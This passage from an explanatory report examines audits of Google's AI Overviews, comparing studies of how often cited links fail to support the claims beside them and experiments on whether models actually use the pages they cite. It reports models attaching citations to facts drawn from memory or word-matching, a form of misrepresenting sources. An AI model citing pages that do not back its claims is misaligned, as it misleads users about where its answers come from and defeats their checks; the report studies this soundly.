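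That 12 per cent probably overstates the problem in SimpleQA as a whole. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. If a question's expected answer is wrong, a correct response is marked incorrect, so this method tends to keep faulty questions.

Errors in the questions could have lowered the measured accuracy. If 3 per cent of Oumi's 1,609 questions were faulty, or about 48, Google might have been right on many of them. Removing all 48 from the 137 overviews counted as incorrect would raise the accuracy from 91 to 94 per cent. If 12 per cent were faulty, there would be more faulty questions than overviews counted as incorrect.

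Errors in SimpleQA's answers affect the finding about links much less. HallOumi++ compared each overview with the cited passages, not with SimpleQA's answer, so a faulty answer can only move an overview between the correct and incorrect groups. Even if all 137 overviews marked incorrect were actually correct and fully supported, 842 of 1,609 correct overviews (52 per cent) would still be ungrounded.

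Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions of the test differ by no more than about three percentage points. This similarity doesn't show that the errors made no difference, because the second version is harder as well as cleaner. Cleaning up the questions and allowing a margin for numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4 per cent. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that the leading models all got right, and the score dropped to 55.6 per cent, close to the original 55.1.

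Webb also suggests that readers may not want Google's product tested on Google's dataset. But that dataset, SimpleQA Verified, consists largely of questions that Oumi had already put to Google, so Oumi could have reported results for that subset alongside its full results, using the corrected answers and running no new searches. If the subset produced usable overviews at the same rate as the full set, there would be about 370 of them, enough to estimate the ungrounded share to within about five percentage points.

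### Objection 3: the questions are not what people search for

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said of the study, "It doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google," according to the Miami Herald text. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon called the objection "somewhat valid" in the interview with Ortiz, but said independent evaluations are crucial for avoiding conflicts of interest.

The trainers who wrote SimpleQA's questions were looking for ones that OpenAI's models would get wrong, not trying to imitate searches. One question asks for the name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. About a third of the answers are dates, and Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. Overviews on nearly identical questions are likely to succeed or fail together, so such clusters make Oumi's sampling error somewhat larger than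 the usual formula implies.

This objection applies to both accuracy and support. The analysis probably understates accuracy on ordinary questions, since questions chosen to defeat AI models should produce more errors. The effect of these questions on support is unclear, because obscure facts make good links harder to find, but short overviews contain fewer claims that could lack support.

Webb's comparison of scores does not address this. Google's preferred alternative, SimpleQA Verified, would not address it either, because it contains the same kind of question. A fair test would use a sample of real searches, which Google has but outside researchers lack.

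In its three objections, Google did not dispute that many links in AI Overviews failed to support the text beside them. It has not published its own figure for how often this happens.

### Google's 28 per cent

The Times reported Oumi's results alongside a Google result that it described as similar, in which Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28 per cent of the time. The newspaper did not name Google's test, but it was almost certainly SimpleQA Verified, on which Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 72.1 per cent, which leaves 27.9 per cent.

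The two results measure different things. On SimpleQA Verified, a model answers only from what it learned in training. Google told the Times that AI Overviews were more accurate than Gemini alone because they draw on search results. Oumi found 9 per cent of overviews incorrect, which is consistent with Google's claim. The remaining 28 per cent on SimpleQA Verified may include questions that the model declined to answer as well as wrong answers, because the test grades the two separately.

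Haas and colleagues advise against using SimpleQA Verified for models with search because their scores are "near perfect". The 9 per cent error rate therefore seems rather high for a product built on a search engine. Errors in the original SimpleQA and the less capable Flash model that Search was probably running may each explain part of it.

The 28 per cent figure is not relevant to links, because a model answering from memory doesn't cite any. Two other tests in the FACTS suite are more relevant. One measures how well models answer with a search tool, and the other measures whether their answers stay within a text they have been given. But both are run on models under laboratory conditions, not on the overviews Google shows to users. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google should welcome outside scrutiny because it has not published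 comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own.

### Commercial interests

All three companies had something to gain or lose. Former Apple and Google engineers run Oumi, according to VentureBeat. The company sells tools for building specialised AI models, and HallOumi is a showcase for them. Webb's account of the study includes an invitation to build similar models on Oumi's platform and an offer of free credits. A high rate of unsupported claims is good publicity for a company whose technology detects them. Google was defending one of its most visible products, and recommended its own benchmark, on which a Gemini model came first.

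The Times competes with AI search products for readers and is in court with several technology companies. Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026) covers its disputes with OpenAI and Microsoft and with Perplexity, an AI search company. According to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026), the Times argues that Perplexity's product replaces visits to publishers' websites, and the newspaper's complaint quotes the slogan "skip the links". Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the Times has also accused Brave Software of selling scraped news articles to AI companies.

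None of these cases is against Google. Other companies have sued Google over AI Overviews, including Chegg and Penske Media, which lost before a federal judge in autumn 2026. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) covers the ruling. The Times also had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, which made the benchmark, since OpenAI is one of the companies it is suing.

These interests are a good reason to want an independent check of the judge, though they don't show that anyone distorted the results. Anyone can download the first HallOumi, its training data and its benchmark. But HallOumi++, which produced the 57 per cent figure, was still unreleased in April 2026, so outsiders could not rerun it.

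## Other audits of AI answers against their cited pages

In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews against the cited pages, the largest independent check of this kind. The team did not sell a claim checker, and the US National Science Foundation partly funded the work. The cited pages failed to support 11 per cent of claims, compared with 33 per cent in Oumi's analysis. But 58 per cent of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, almost the same share that Oumi found among correct overviews.

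### The Washington University audit

Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, the researchers exported the trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends and searched for them on Google from a server in Northern Virginia. Their software typed each query one character at a time, with random pauses, in a fresh browser with no search history. Of the 55,393 queries, 7,583 produced an overview. Sport accounted for about half of the queries and more than a third of the overviews. Many queries trended on several days, but giving every distinct query equal weight changed the share of supported claims by only 0.14 percentage points.

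The software then downloaded the linked pages, including PDFs, and extracted their main text. The judge model received this full text, along with the highlighted passages to help it find the part of the page that Google meant to cite.

Xu and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, to split each overview into single-fact claims, leaving out opinions, advice and duplicates. Grok then compared the claims with all the pages the overview cited and gave each claim one of five labels. Its instructions included a warning about swapped details. If an overview gives two films each other's release dates, for example, both dates appear in the sources, but both claims are wrong.

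| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly states the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support the claim in broader or less precise terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with one another | 1,367 | 1.4% |

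The last three labels together make up the 11.0 per cent. Omissions were 2.6 times as common as contradictions, so a user who checks an unsupported claim is more likely to find that the cited page doesn't mention it than that the page contradicts it.

When Xu and colleagues calculated results by overview, they left out 80 overviews with no checkable claims and 12 that linked only to social media. The cited pages fully supported 3,141 (41.9 per cent) of the remaining 7,491. In the median overview, they supported 93 per cent of the claims, and in 61.8 per cent of overviews they supported at least 90 per cent. They supported fewer than half of the claims in 205 overviews, including 64 in which they supported none.

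Two graduate students checked both steps by hand. In 100 overviews, they found fault with only 24 of the 1,379 claims that Grok had extracted, but they also found 273 facts that it had missed. Grok missed at least one fact in 62 of the overviews. A missed fact can't fail the check, so the true share of fully supported overviews is probably somewhat lower than 41.9 per cent.

The students also reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two, Grok had rated the claim too favourably. The students found no mistakes among the 60 verdicts of "Omitted", "Incorrect" or "Ambiguous", so it is unlikely that more than about 5 per cent of such verdicts are wrong (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). An overly strict judge is therefore not a good explanation for the 11 per cent. The students worked from the pages that Grok had matched to each claim, but Grok was instructed to list no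 pages for omitted claims, and the paper doesn't explain what the students read in those cases.

Errors in the other direction, where Grok passed claims that lacked support, could change the result more. Grok made one mistake in 20 "Clear" verdicts and one in 20 "Vague" verdicts, a rate of 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of all the claims it passed lacked support, the share of unsupported claims would be 15.5 per cent instead of 11.0. But the claim wrongly marked "Clear" may have deserved "Vague", which also counts as supported.

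### Social media pages and live weather data

The software did not read pages on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, YouTube and other social platforms, which often require a login and block automated visitors. About 14 per cent of the links led to these platforms. If an overview took one fact from a YouTube video and the rest from a newspaper article, Grok received only the article and would probably have labelled the fact from the video "Omitted".

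Xu and colleagues counted 5,658 omitted and contradicted claims, 59.9 per cent of the total, in overviews with at least one social media link. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0 to 5.3 per cent.

This lower estimate is very generous to Google. If social media links were spread evenly among overviews, about 71 per cent of overviews with eight links would have at least one (1 − 0.858⁸), so the presence of such a link is weak evidence that the linked page contains the missing claim. The estimate also departs from the study's rules, under which a claim that one page contradicts fails even if another page supports it. If the unread pages could change the verdict only on omitted claims, the share would fall to about 6.7 per cent.

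Xu and colleagues give no such lower estimate for whole overviews. It would have to be below 58 per cent and could well be below half, because some overviews would count as fully supported if just one of their claims were reclassified as supported.

Grok rejected some accurate claims because the cited pages had changed. For weather searches, Google puts temperatures and chances of rain from its own data feeds into the overview and links to forecast pages that change constantly. The researchers' software often saved those pages hours or days later, when the numbers were different. In the climate category, only 48.2 per cent of claims had support. Queries about school closures had a similar effect in the jobs and education category, where the share rose from 76.9 to 87.7 per cent once the researchers removed such queries.

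These cases hardly affect the total, because only 128 of the 7,583 overviews were about climate. If those overviews had the average number of claims, leaving them out would lower the overall share of unsupported claims to about 10.3 per cent. The cases are also not purely measurement errors, because a user who opens the forecast page the next morning can't confirm the previous day's temperature either.

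### Why the two audits found similar shares of ungrounded answers

The two audits took place within about two months of each other, after Google had made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews, but they differed in nearly every other respect.

| | Oumi, February 2026 | Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4,326 SimpleQA questions | 55,393 trending searches |
| Overviews checked | 1,609 | 7,491 |
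| Text checked | Highlighted passages | Full text of the cited pages, except social media |
| Judge model | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
| Claims per overview | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| Claim-level rate (claims without support) | 33% | 11% |
| Answer-level rate (overviews with at least one such claim) | 57% of correct overviews | 58% of all overviews checked |

Xu and colleagues had no answer key for their queries, so their 58 per cent covers right and wrong answers alike.

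The claim-level rates differ by a factor of three, but the answer-level rates are almost equal because the overviews in the Washington University audit had more than four times as many claims. Assuming again that claims fail independently, the chance of a fully supported overview works out as follows:

Oumi: (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 0.30, so 70 per cent of overviews would be ungrounded.

Xu and colleagues: (1 − 0.11)¹³ ≈ 0.22, so 78 per cent would be ungrounded.

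A claim-level rate of 11 per cent would leave 30 per cent of overviews ungrounded if each made three claims, while a rate of 33 per cent would leave more than 99 per cent ungrounded if each made 13. The match between 57 and 58 per cent is therefore largely a coincidence, and neither figure can be used to confirm the other. Both do show that overviews often contain at least one statement without a source.

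The actual rates of ungrounded answers are lower than these calculations predict, partly because overviews vary in length. Suppose that half of the overviews have five claims and the other half have 21. The average is still 13, but 56 per cent of the short ones and 9 per cent of the long ones would be fully supported. Overall, 68 per cent would be ungrounded, compared with 78 per cent if every overview had 13 claims.

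Unsupported claims also tend to occur together. An overview about tomorrow's weather may have ten figures that all fail for the same reason, and an overview with one irrelevant link may have several claims that depend on it. Grok found 10,816 unsupported claims in 4,350 overviews, an average of 2.5 in each. If each overview had 13 claims and they failed independently, the average would have been about 1.8. The 64 overviews with no supported claims are also hard to explain by chance, unless nearly all of them were very short. This clustering leaves more overviews with no unsupported claims.

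The claim-level rates are not directly comparable either, since Oumi's claims were probably whole sentences and Grok's were single facts. If each fact independently has an 11 per cent chance of lacking support, a sentence with three facts has a 30 per cent chance of containing an unsupported one, and a sentence with four has a 37 per cent chance. Oumi's 33 per cent lies between the two, so the difference in how the audits divided the text could account for the entire gap.

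### Highlighted passages and whole pages

Another possible reason for the gap is that Oumi ignored everything on a page outside the highlighted passage. For this to explain the whole gap, two-thirds of the claims that Oumi found unsupported would need support elsewhere on the same pages. Correct but ungrounded overviews had an average of about 1.7 unsupported claims, as they would if 30 per cent had one such claim and 70 per cent had two. With that split, if each claim had a two-in-three chance of support elsewhere on the page, about half of these overviews would be fully supported. The share of correct overviews that are ungrounded would then fall from 57 to 28 per cent.

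Under the same assumptions, a much smaller effect would still bring the share down to 50 per cent. Only about 26 per cent of the unsupported claims would need support elsewhere on the page. Oumi's "more than half" therefore applies to the highlighted passages and may not hold for the pages as a whole. Xu and colleagues collected both the passages and the full pages but did not report separate results for the passages.

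*Does the Citation Matter?*, a study by researchers at Northwestern University, applied Oumi's first, public HallOumi model to whole cited pages. In September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and received 3,481 overviews. HallOumi processed each cited page in overlapping sections because many were too long to process at once. It found support for only 47.1 per cent of the 12,175 statements it could check. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

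HallOumi turned out to be stricter than people. Two researchers judged 100 of the statements themselves and disagreed with the model on 19. In 16 of those cases, they found support that HallOumi had missed. The researchers therefore corrected the result with a standard formula for imperfect tests. It uses the model's sensitivity, here the share of supported statements that it recognises (51 of 67, or 76.1 per cent), and its specificity, the share of unsupported statements that it rejects (30 of 33, or 90.9 per cent):

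corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567.

Even with whole pages and a correction for the strict judge, only about 57 per cent of the statements had support in the pages cited for them. The 95 per cent interval was wide, at 45 to 69 per cent, because the hand-checked sample was small.

This is far from the Washington University result for health, which was the best category in that audit, with support for 94.8 per cent of claims, although it contained only 74 overviews. Both teams checked claims against whole pages, so something else must explain the difference. The Northwestern team accepted support only from the links attached to a statement, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted it from any link in the overview. The HealthBench questions were also much longer than ordinary searches, with a median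 of 31 words. But length alone does not explain much, because HallOumi found support for 49.9 per cent of statements for single questions of up to 44 words, only slightly more than for the full set.

The Northwestern rules were lenient in some respects. A statement was a whole paragraph or bullet point, and it passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. The researchers also left out factual statements with no link, which made up another 20.8 per cent of all statements. More than 300 overviews had no links. The share of supported statements in an overview had almost no correlation with its score for accuracy and completeness, which the researchers based on criteria written by physicians.

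HallOumi's benchmark scores suggested that its errors are mostly missed unsupported claims, but in the Northwestern hand check, on these long web pages, it mostly erred by flagging supported claims as unsupported. If HallOumi++ made errors at the same rates, the formula would raise Oumi's share of supported claims from 67 to 86 per cent, close to the 89 per cent that Xu and colleagues found.

That correction is probably too large. HallOumi++ is a newer model, although *Does the Citation Matter?* describes Oumi as having used the same one, and it had only short passages to read. Oumi checked roughly 75 claims by hand. At the Northwestern error rates, about 15 of them would have been false alarms, but the rate Webb reports implies about two mistakes. Still, a somewhat strict judge may explain part of the gap.

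Sentence-sized claims, highlighted passages and a strict judge could each explain most or all of the difference between 33 and 11 per cent. Together, their full effects would have made Oumi's rate higher than it was, unless the links for SimpleQA questions were better than those for trending searches. Nobody has tested the same overviews both ways, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Audits with human graders

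Before the name AI Overviews existed, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used human graders to check the answers of early AI search engines against their citations. It measured citation recall, the share of statements that the citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An answer with one link that supports every statement and five irrelevant links would have high recall but low precision. The graded answers were often fluent and seemed useful, but they frequently contained unsupported statements or inaccurate citations. Oumi's claim-level figure is close to a measure of recall. Neither Oumi nor Xu and colleagues report precision, so irrelevant links don't lower an overview's score in either audit.

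In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested AI Overviews but did not compare them with the pages the Overviews cited. In April 2025, they ran 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy through Google, most of them real queries from a public collection of Bing searches. Overviews appeared for 84 per cent of the questions. On 322 results pages, Google showed both an Overview and a featured snippet, and human coders compared the two answers.

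About a third of these pairs were inconsistent. In 18.7 per cent of all pairs, numbers such as ages or periods of time did not match. Direct contradictions, such as "safe" and "unsafe", made up only 1.8 per cent, and other mismatches made up 11.8 per cent. When only the text that Google highlights in each answer was compared, 41 per cent of pairs were inconsistent. One pair gave conflicting advice about eating feta cheese during pregnancy, which carries a risk of listeria infection and miscarriage. Only 11 per cent of the overviews advised consulting a health professional.

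When an overview and a featured snippet are inconsistent, we can't tell from that alone which is wrong, or whether the overview's links supported it. Xu and colleagues say this audit found inconsistencies between overviews and their cited sources, but Hu and colleagues did not measure those. They also found 157 overviews in the code of the results pages that Google had generated and then hidden from users. Where a hidden overview had a matching featured snippet, the two were consistent only 31 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for visible overviews. Google therefore seems to withhold some of its worse answers, which are left out of audits like Oumi's that use only what appears on the screen.

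The closest parallel to Oumi's results comes from medical questions put to other companies' chatbots. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 1,200 questions that GPT-4 wrote from pages from the Mayo Clinic, the medical reference service UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and checked each one against the full text of every source in the same answer, counting a statement as supported if at least one source backed it.

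This study also used AI to grade AI, but it tested its judge better than Oumi did. Three doctors independently reviewed 284 pairs of statements and sources, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88 per cent of the time, which was more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. A suitable model can therefore do this kind of work about as well as experts, although this result is little evidence of how well HallOumi++ does it.

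Only one of the five models, a version of GPT-4 connected to Microsoft's Bing, could search the web. About 30 per cent of its statements had no support in its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Google's Gemini Pro was tested without web access, so its results do not apply to Google Search. The models without web access often made up their sources, and only 40 to 70 per cent of the web addresses they gave led to a real page.

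Unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers here too. In a separate check, 72 responses contained 330 statements, an average of 4.6 each. If each statement in an answer of that length had an independent 30 per cent chance of being unsupported, about 81 per cent of answers would contain at least one unsupported statement, far more than the actual share.

The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of statements were again unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. Oumi's figures, about a third of claims and just over half of answers, are therefore not unusual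 for an AI product that searches the web, even when the judge reads whole pages. However, these models are now old, and giving medical advice is a different task from naming a year or a place.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. Most audits of AI answers about news combine the second question with others, so their figures are hard to compare with Oumi's.

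The largest of these audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers to news questions in 14 languages. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini assistant, but not AI Overviews. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious problems with sources affected 31 per cent of answers, and major errors of accuracy affected 20 per cent.

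Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant. The press release, EBU (2025), attributes this largely to poor sourcing. The result is a reason for concern about AI Overviews, which is built on the same family of models, but the two products find and display their sources differently. The journalists also judged how serious each problem was, while Oumi counted any unsupported claim, however minor, so the journalists' figure of 31 per cent would probably have been higher under Oumi's rule.

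The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. No repeat study appears to have come out in 2026, so it is unknown whether Gemini's sourcing has improved under the newer models.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt, rather than whether cited pages supported an answer. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from every article, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. The tools included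 Gemini but not AI Overviews.

The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined to answer. Some made up links. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee that the company's tool would cite the publisher correctly.

Some tools also linked to syndicated or copied versions of an article instead of the original. Oumi's check would not catch this misattribution, because a copy has the same text as the original and so supports the same claims.

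## Why a correct answer can come with links that do not support it

Google writes an overview in one step and chooses which links to display in another. The company described both steps in November 2026 in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a new documentation page for website owners.

According to the passages Schwartz quotes, Google starts with the ranked results of a web search, checks that they are relevant, and gives the model snippets from them as the basis for the overview. The model may also run related searches on different parts of the question, which Google calls query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide to AI search, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model also searches for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them.

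The model writes the overview from these results, then links to pages that support what it has written, a step Google calls "corroboration". Google then decides how to display the links, weighing the relevance and quality of the supporting pages against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

A page can corroborate a statement without being its source. Because layout and diversity affect which links Google shows, it could leave out the only page that supports a claim, perhaps because the overview already has enough links. The documentation doesn't describe this happening, but the steps above don't rule it out.

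Some links may also come from outside the material the model used. According to an earlier guide, Google's *AI features and your website*, the models identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated" so that Google can show a wider range of links. The current guide does not include that sentence.

Google also runs checks before it shows an overview. *What Google reads, shows and hides in its AI answers* (2026), a report by the search-optimisation firm RESONEO, summarises Google's documentation of these checks. Google filters out spam and unsafe pages during the search and, after the model has written the text, checks whether it is grounded in the sources. Google says in its 2025 paper that it aims to show overviews only when it has high confidence in their quality, and to limit them where the web has little good information. The hidden overviews that Hu and colleagues found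 in Google's results pages would be consistent with such a check.

Yet many unsupported claims pass Google's check. The check may fail to detect them, or it may compare the text with everything the model retrieved, including pages the user never sees. In that case, a claim could pass Google's check and fail Oumi's without either check being wrong.

A Google patent from 2023, "Generative Summaries for Search Results", outlines a similar process. According to RESONEO, the system selects documents from the search results, extracts snippets and has a language model write a summary from them. RESONEO does not cover when the system attaches links, and a patent does not show what a company uses.

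Some evidence suggests that Gemini can keep track of sources while it writes. RESONEO cites Dan Petrovic of DEJAN AI, who analysed leaked Gemini instructions. In these instructions, each retrieved result has a marker, such as 6.2 for the second result of the sixth search, which the model can attach to its claims. But the leak concerned Gemini in general, and AI Overviews use a customised version.

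### Possible causes

Outsiders can't see what text Gemini received for a particular overview, so they can't establish why a claim lacks support. In 16 captures of Google's AI results, RESONEO found no trace of the related searches, which run entirely on Google's servers. The audits still provide some evidence about the possible causes, which have different consequences. The table applies each cause to the invented Port Ellery overview's claim that the lighthouse has had no keeper since 1974.

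| Possible cause | How it would happen at Port Ellery | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The model used facts from its training | Gemini produced the date from training, and Google linked to a page about the lighthouse | None of the pages Gemini received has the date |
| The source is not among the links | A newspaper article gave the date, but Google did not display it | The date is in the retrieved text but not on the linked pages |
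| The support is elsewhere on the page | The date is three paragraphs below the highlighted passage | The claim fails a check of the passage but passes a check of the page |
| The model combined sources | One page dates the lamp's automation to 1974, and another mentions that the last keeper left when that happened | No single page states the claim, but together they imply it |
| The model added details | The user asked only for the opening year | The answer to the question has support more often than the rest, and longer overviews fail more often |

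These causes can overlap. For example, an overview that adds details makes more claims that its links could fail to support, but those details must still come from training or some source.

Support elsewhere on the page can't explain every case, because both Xu and colleagues and the Northwestern team found unsupported claims even when they checked full pages. Google's description of snippets also complicates those audits. If Gemini received only a snippet, a date further down the page could help a user confirm the claim, but Gemini didn't get it from there. Google doesn't specify in its documentation how long the snippets are or whether they match the passages that links highlight.

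The evidence that AI Overviews use sources they don't display is more direct, though incomplete. In February 2026, the month of Oumi's second round, RESONEO found a list in the code behind AI Overviews that included pages missing from the visible links. The firm interpreted the list as pages that Google had used for grounding. By July, Google no longer sent the list to the browser, and the addresses it still sent matched the displayed links one for one.

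This difference is still visible in Web Guide, an experimental Google product that groups search results by theme. For one query, it read 21 pages and displayed 12. Its text cited 14 pages, six of which had no visible card. AI Overviews use a separate retrieval channel, so these proportions may not apply to them, but the example shows that a Google product can base its text on pages it doesn't display.

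The source of an answer may not be a web page. According to Google's 2025 paper, AI Overviews work with the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. If a date came from that database, the overview might not link to any page that contains it. The weather figures in the Washington University audit are a known case of this.

Combining sources probably explains less of the problem. HallOumi++ seems to have processed all of an overview's passages together, so it could have accepted a claim that drew on two of them. Xu and colleagues counted reasonable inferences as vague support, but counting all vaguely supported claims as unsupported would raise the unsupported share only from 11.0 to 15.4 per cent. The effect could be larger in Oumi's test, depending on how the company counted claims labelled "inferred".

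Details added to the answer must account for a substantial part of Oumi's result. Roughly 1,400 unsupported claims were spread over 842 correct overviews. If each overview answered the question in one claim, at most 842 of the unsupported claims could have been answers, so at least 40 per cent were about something else. The share could be much higher, because many of the answers presumably had support.

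Finally, the model can misinterpret a page or miss context, as Google acknowledged in a 2025 paper. This would produce contradictions, which made up about 24 per cent of the unsupported claims in the Washington University audit. Omissions made up 63 per cent. They fit better with the model drawing on its training, sources that weren't displayed or, in that audit, social media pages that the researchers' software didn't read.

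### Whether a model used the page it cites

Researchers can test how a model uses what it learned in training when they control the model's input. Most of these experiments test whether the model used the cited page, not whether the page supports the claim.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is also faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document influenced the statement. If Gemini produced the year 1891 from training and then linked to a page that happened to contain it, the citation would be correct but unfaithful, and it would pass Oumi's check. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation and consider it unavoidable in systems that write an answer first and then run a separate search for supporting pages, because those pages did not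 influence the answer.

Their experiment used Command R+, a model that the AI company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model received real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and wrote answers with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and asked the question again. They reasoned that the added phrase contained no useful information, so if the model cited that passage for the phrase, the model was probably just matching words.

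When the phrase was in a random passage, Command R+ cited that passage in 116 of 936 cases, or 12 per cent. The rate was 57 per cent for passages the model had rated as relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for passages it had cited for something else.

The abstract says that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. That figure is how often the model cited a passage after a phrase was planted in it, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. Some of the passages may also have provided real support if they were relevant, as a page about penguins could for the words "Emperor penguin". The experiment is good evidence that matching words influence citations, but a poor measure of how often they do so in normal use.

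van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar weakness inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They used activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's internal signals with signals from another run and see how the output changes. The model's decision to add a citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the passage and the answer referred to the same person or thing. If Gemini relies on similar cues, it could easily link to a page that is about the right subject but lacks the relevant fact. The Facebook link in the Bob Marley answer was of this kind.

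Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test of this kind and found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. This figure is a better guide to ordinary citations than the 57 per cent, but it doesn't measure how often claims are unsupported, because an unfaithful citation may still lead to a page that contains the right fact.

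### Memory against retrieved text

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where a fact came from. They looked for a value, typically a date, that was in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They then replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. For Port Ellery, for example, all the pages might give the opening year as 1921 instead of 1891. The model would then answer 1921 if it used the pages, or still answer 1891 if it relied on its training.

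The study tested six small open models on 800 questions each. Depending on the model, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the answers that could be classified kept the original value.

| Model | Parameters | Answers that kept the original value | Of these, answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 12 of 27 |
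| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 66 of 70 |

The last column is the most relevant to AI Overviews. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of answers from memory still had a citation, even though none of the passages now contained the value. To a user, such an answer would look like Oumi's ungrounded ones, with a correct date and a link to a page that doesn't give it. The same models usually cited a suitable passage when they used the retrieved text, so they were able to cite properly.

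The size of the error in the false date made a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in 4.6 per cent of answers when the false date was two to five years away, and in 16.3 per cent when it was more than a century away. Models seem to fall back on memory more often when a passage looks implausible. Most web pages are not implausible in this way, so the lower figure is probably closer to normal use.

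In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value from the passages, added the value from its training and noted that the source seemed wrong. The main results exclude answers that contained both values without a clear choice between them. Three people classified a sample of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority choice matched the automatic label 83 per cent of the time. Most disagreements involved answers that repeated the false value but disputed it.

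Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an automatic support checker could detect answers that a model had given from memory. It did no better than chance, even when it compared each claim only with the passage cited for it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the checker gave higher average support scores to claims from memory than to claims from the passages, even though the cited passages now gave a different date. Three other checkers of the same type did no better. HallOumi++ is a different and probably more capable model, but the result shows how a check run before an answer is displayed could miss a true but unsupported date.

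These experiments don't show how many of the unsupported claims in AI Overviews come from memory. The models tested are far smaller than the ones Google uses in Search. Abbas and colleagues also tested only facts that the passages originally contained, whereas a model would need its training most for facts that the passages don't mention. The rates they measured could therefore be much too low for the omissions that Xu and colleagues found, or too high for a Google model specially trained to stay close to its sources.

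Google's models can answer many such questions from memory, as Gemini 3 Pro's score on SimpleQA Verified shows. Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG* describes a product for software developers that can let the model answer without Google Search unless a question seems to need it. AI Overviews always start from search results, according to Google's documentation, but a model given search results can still add facts from its training.

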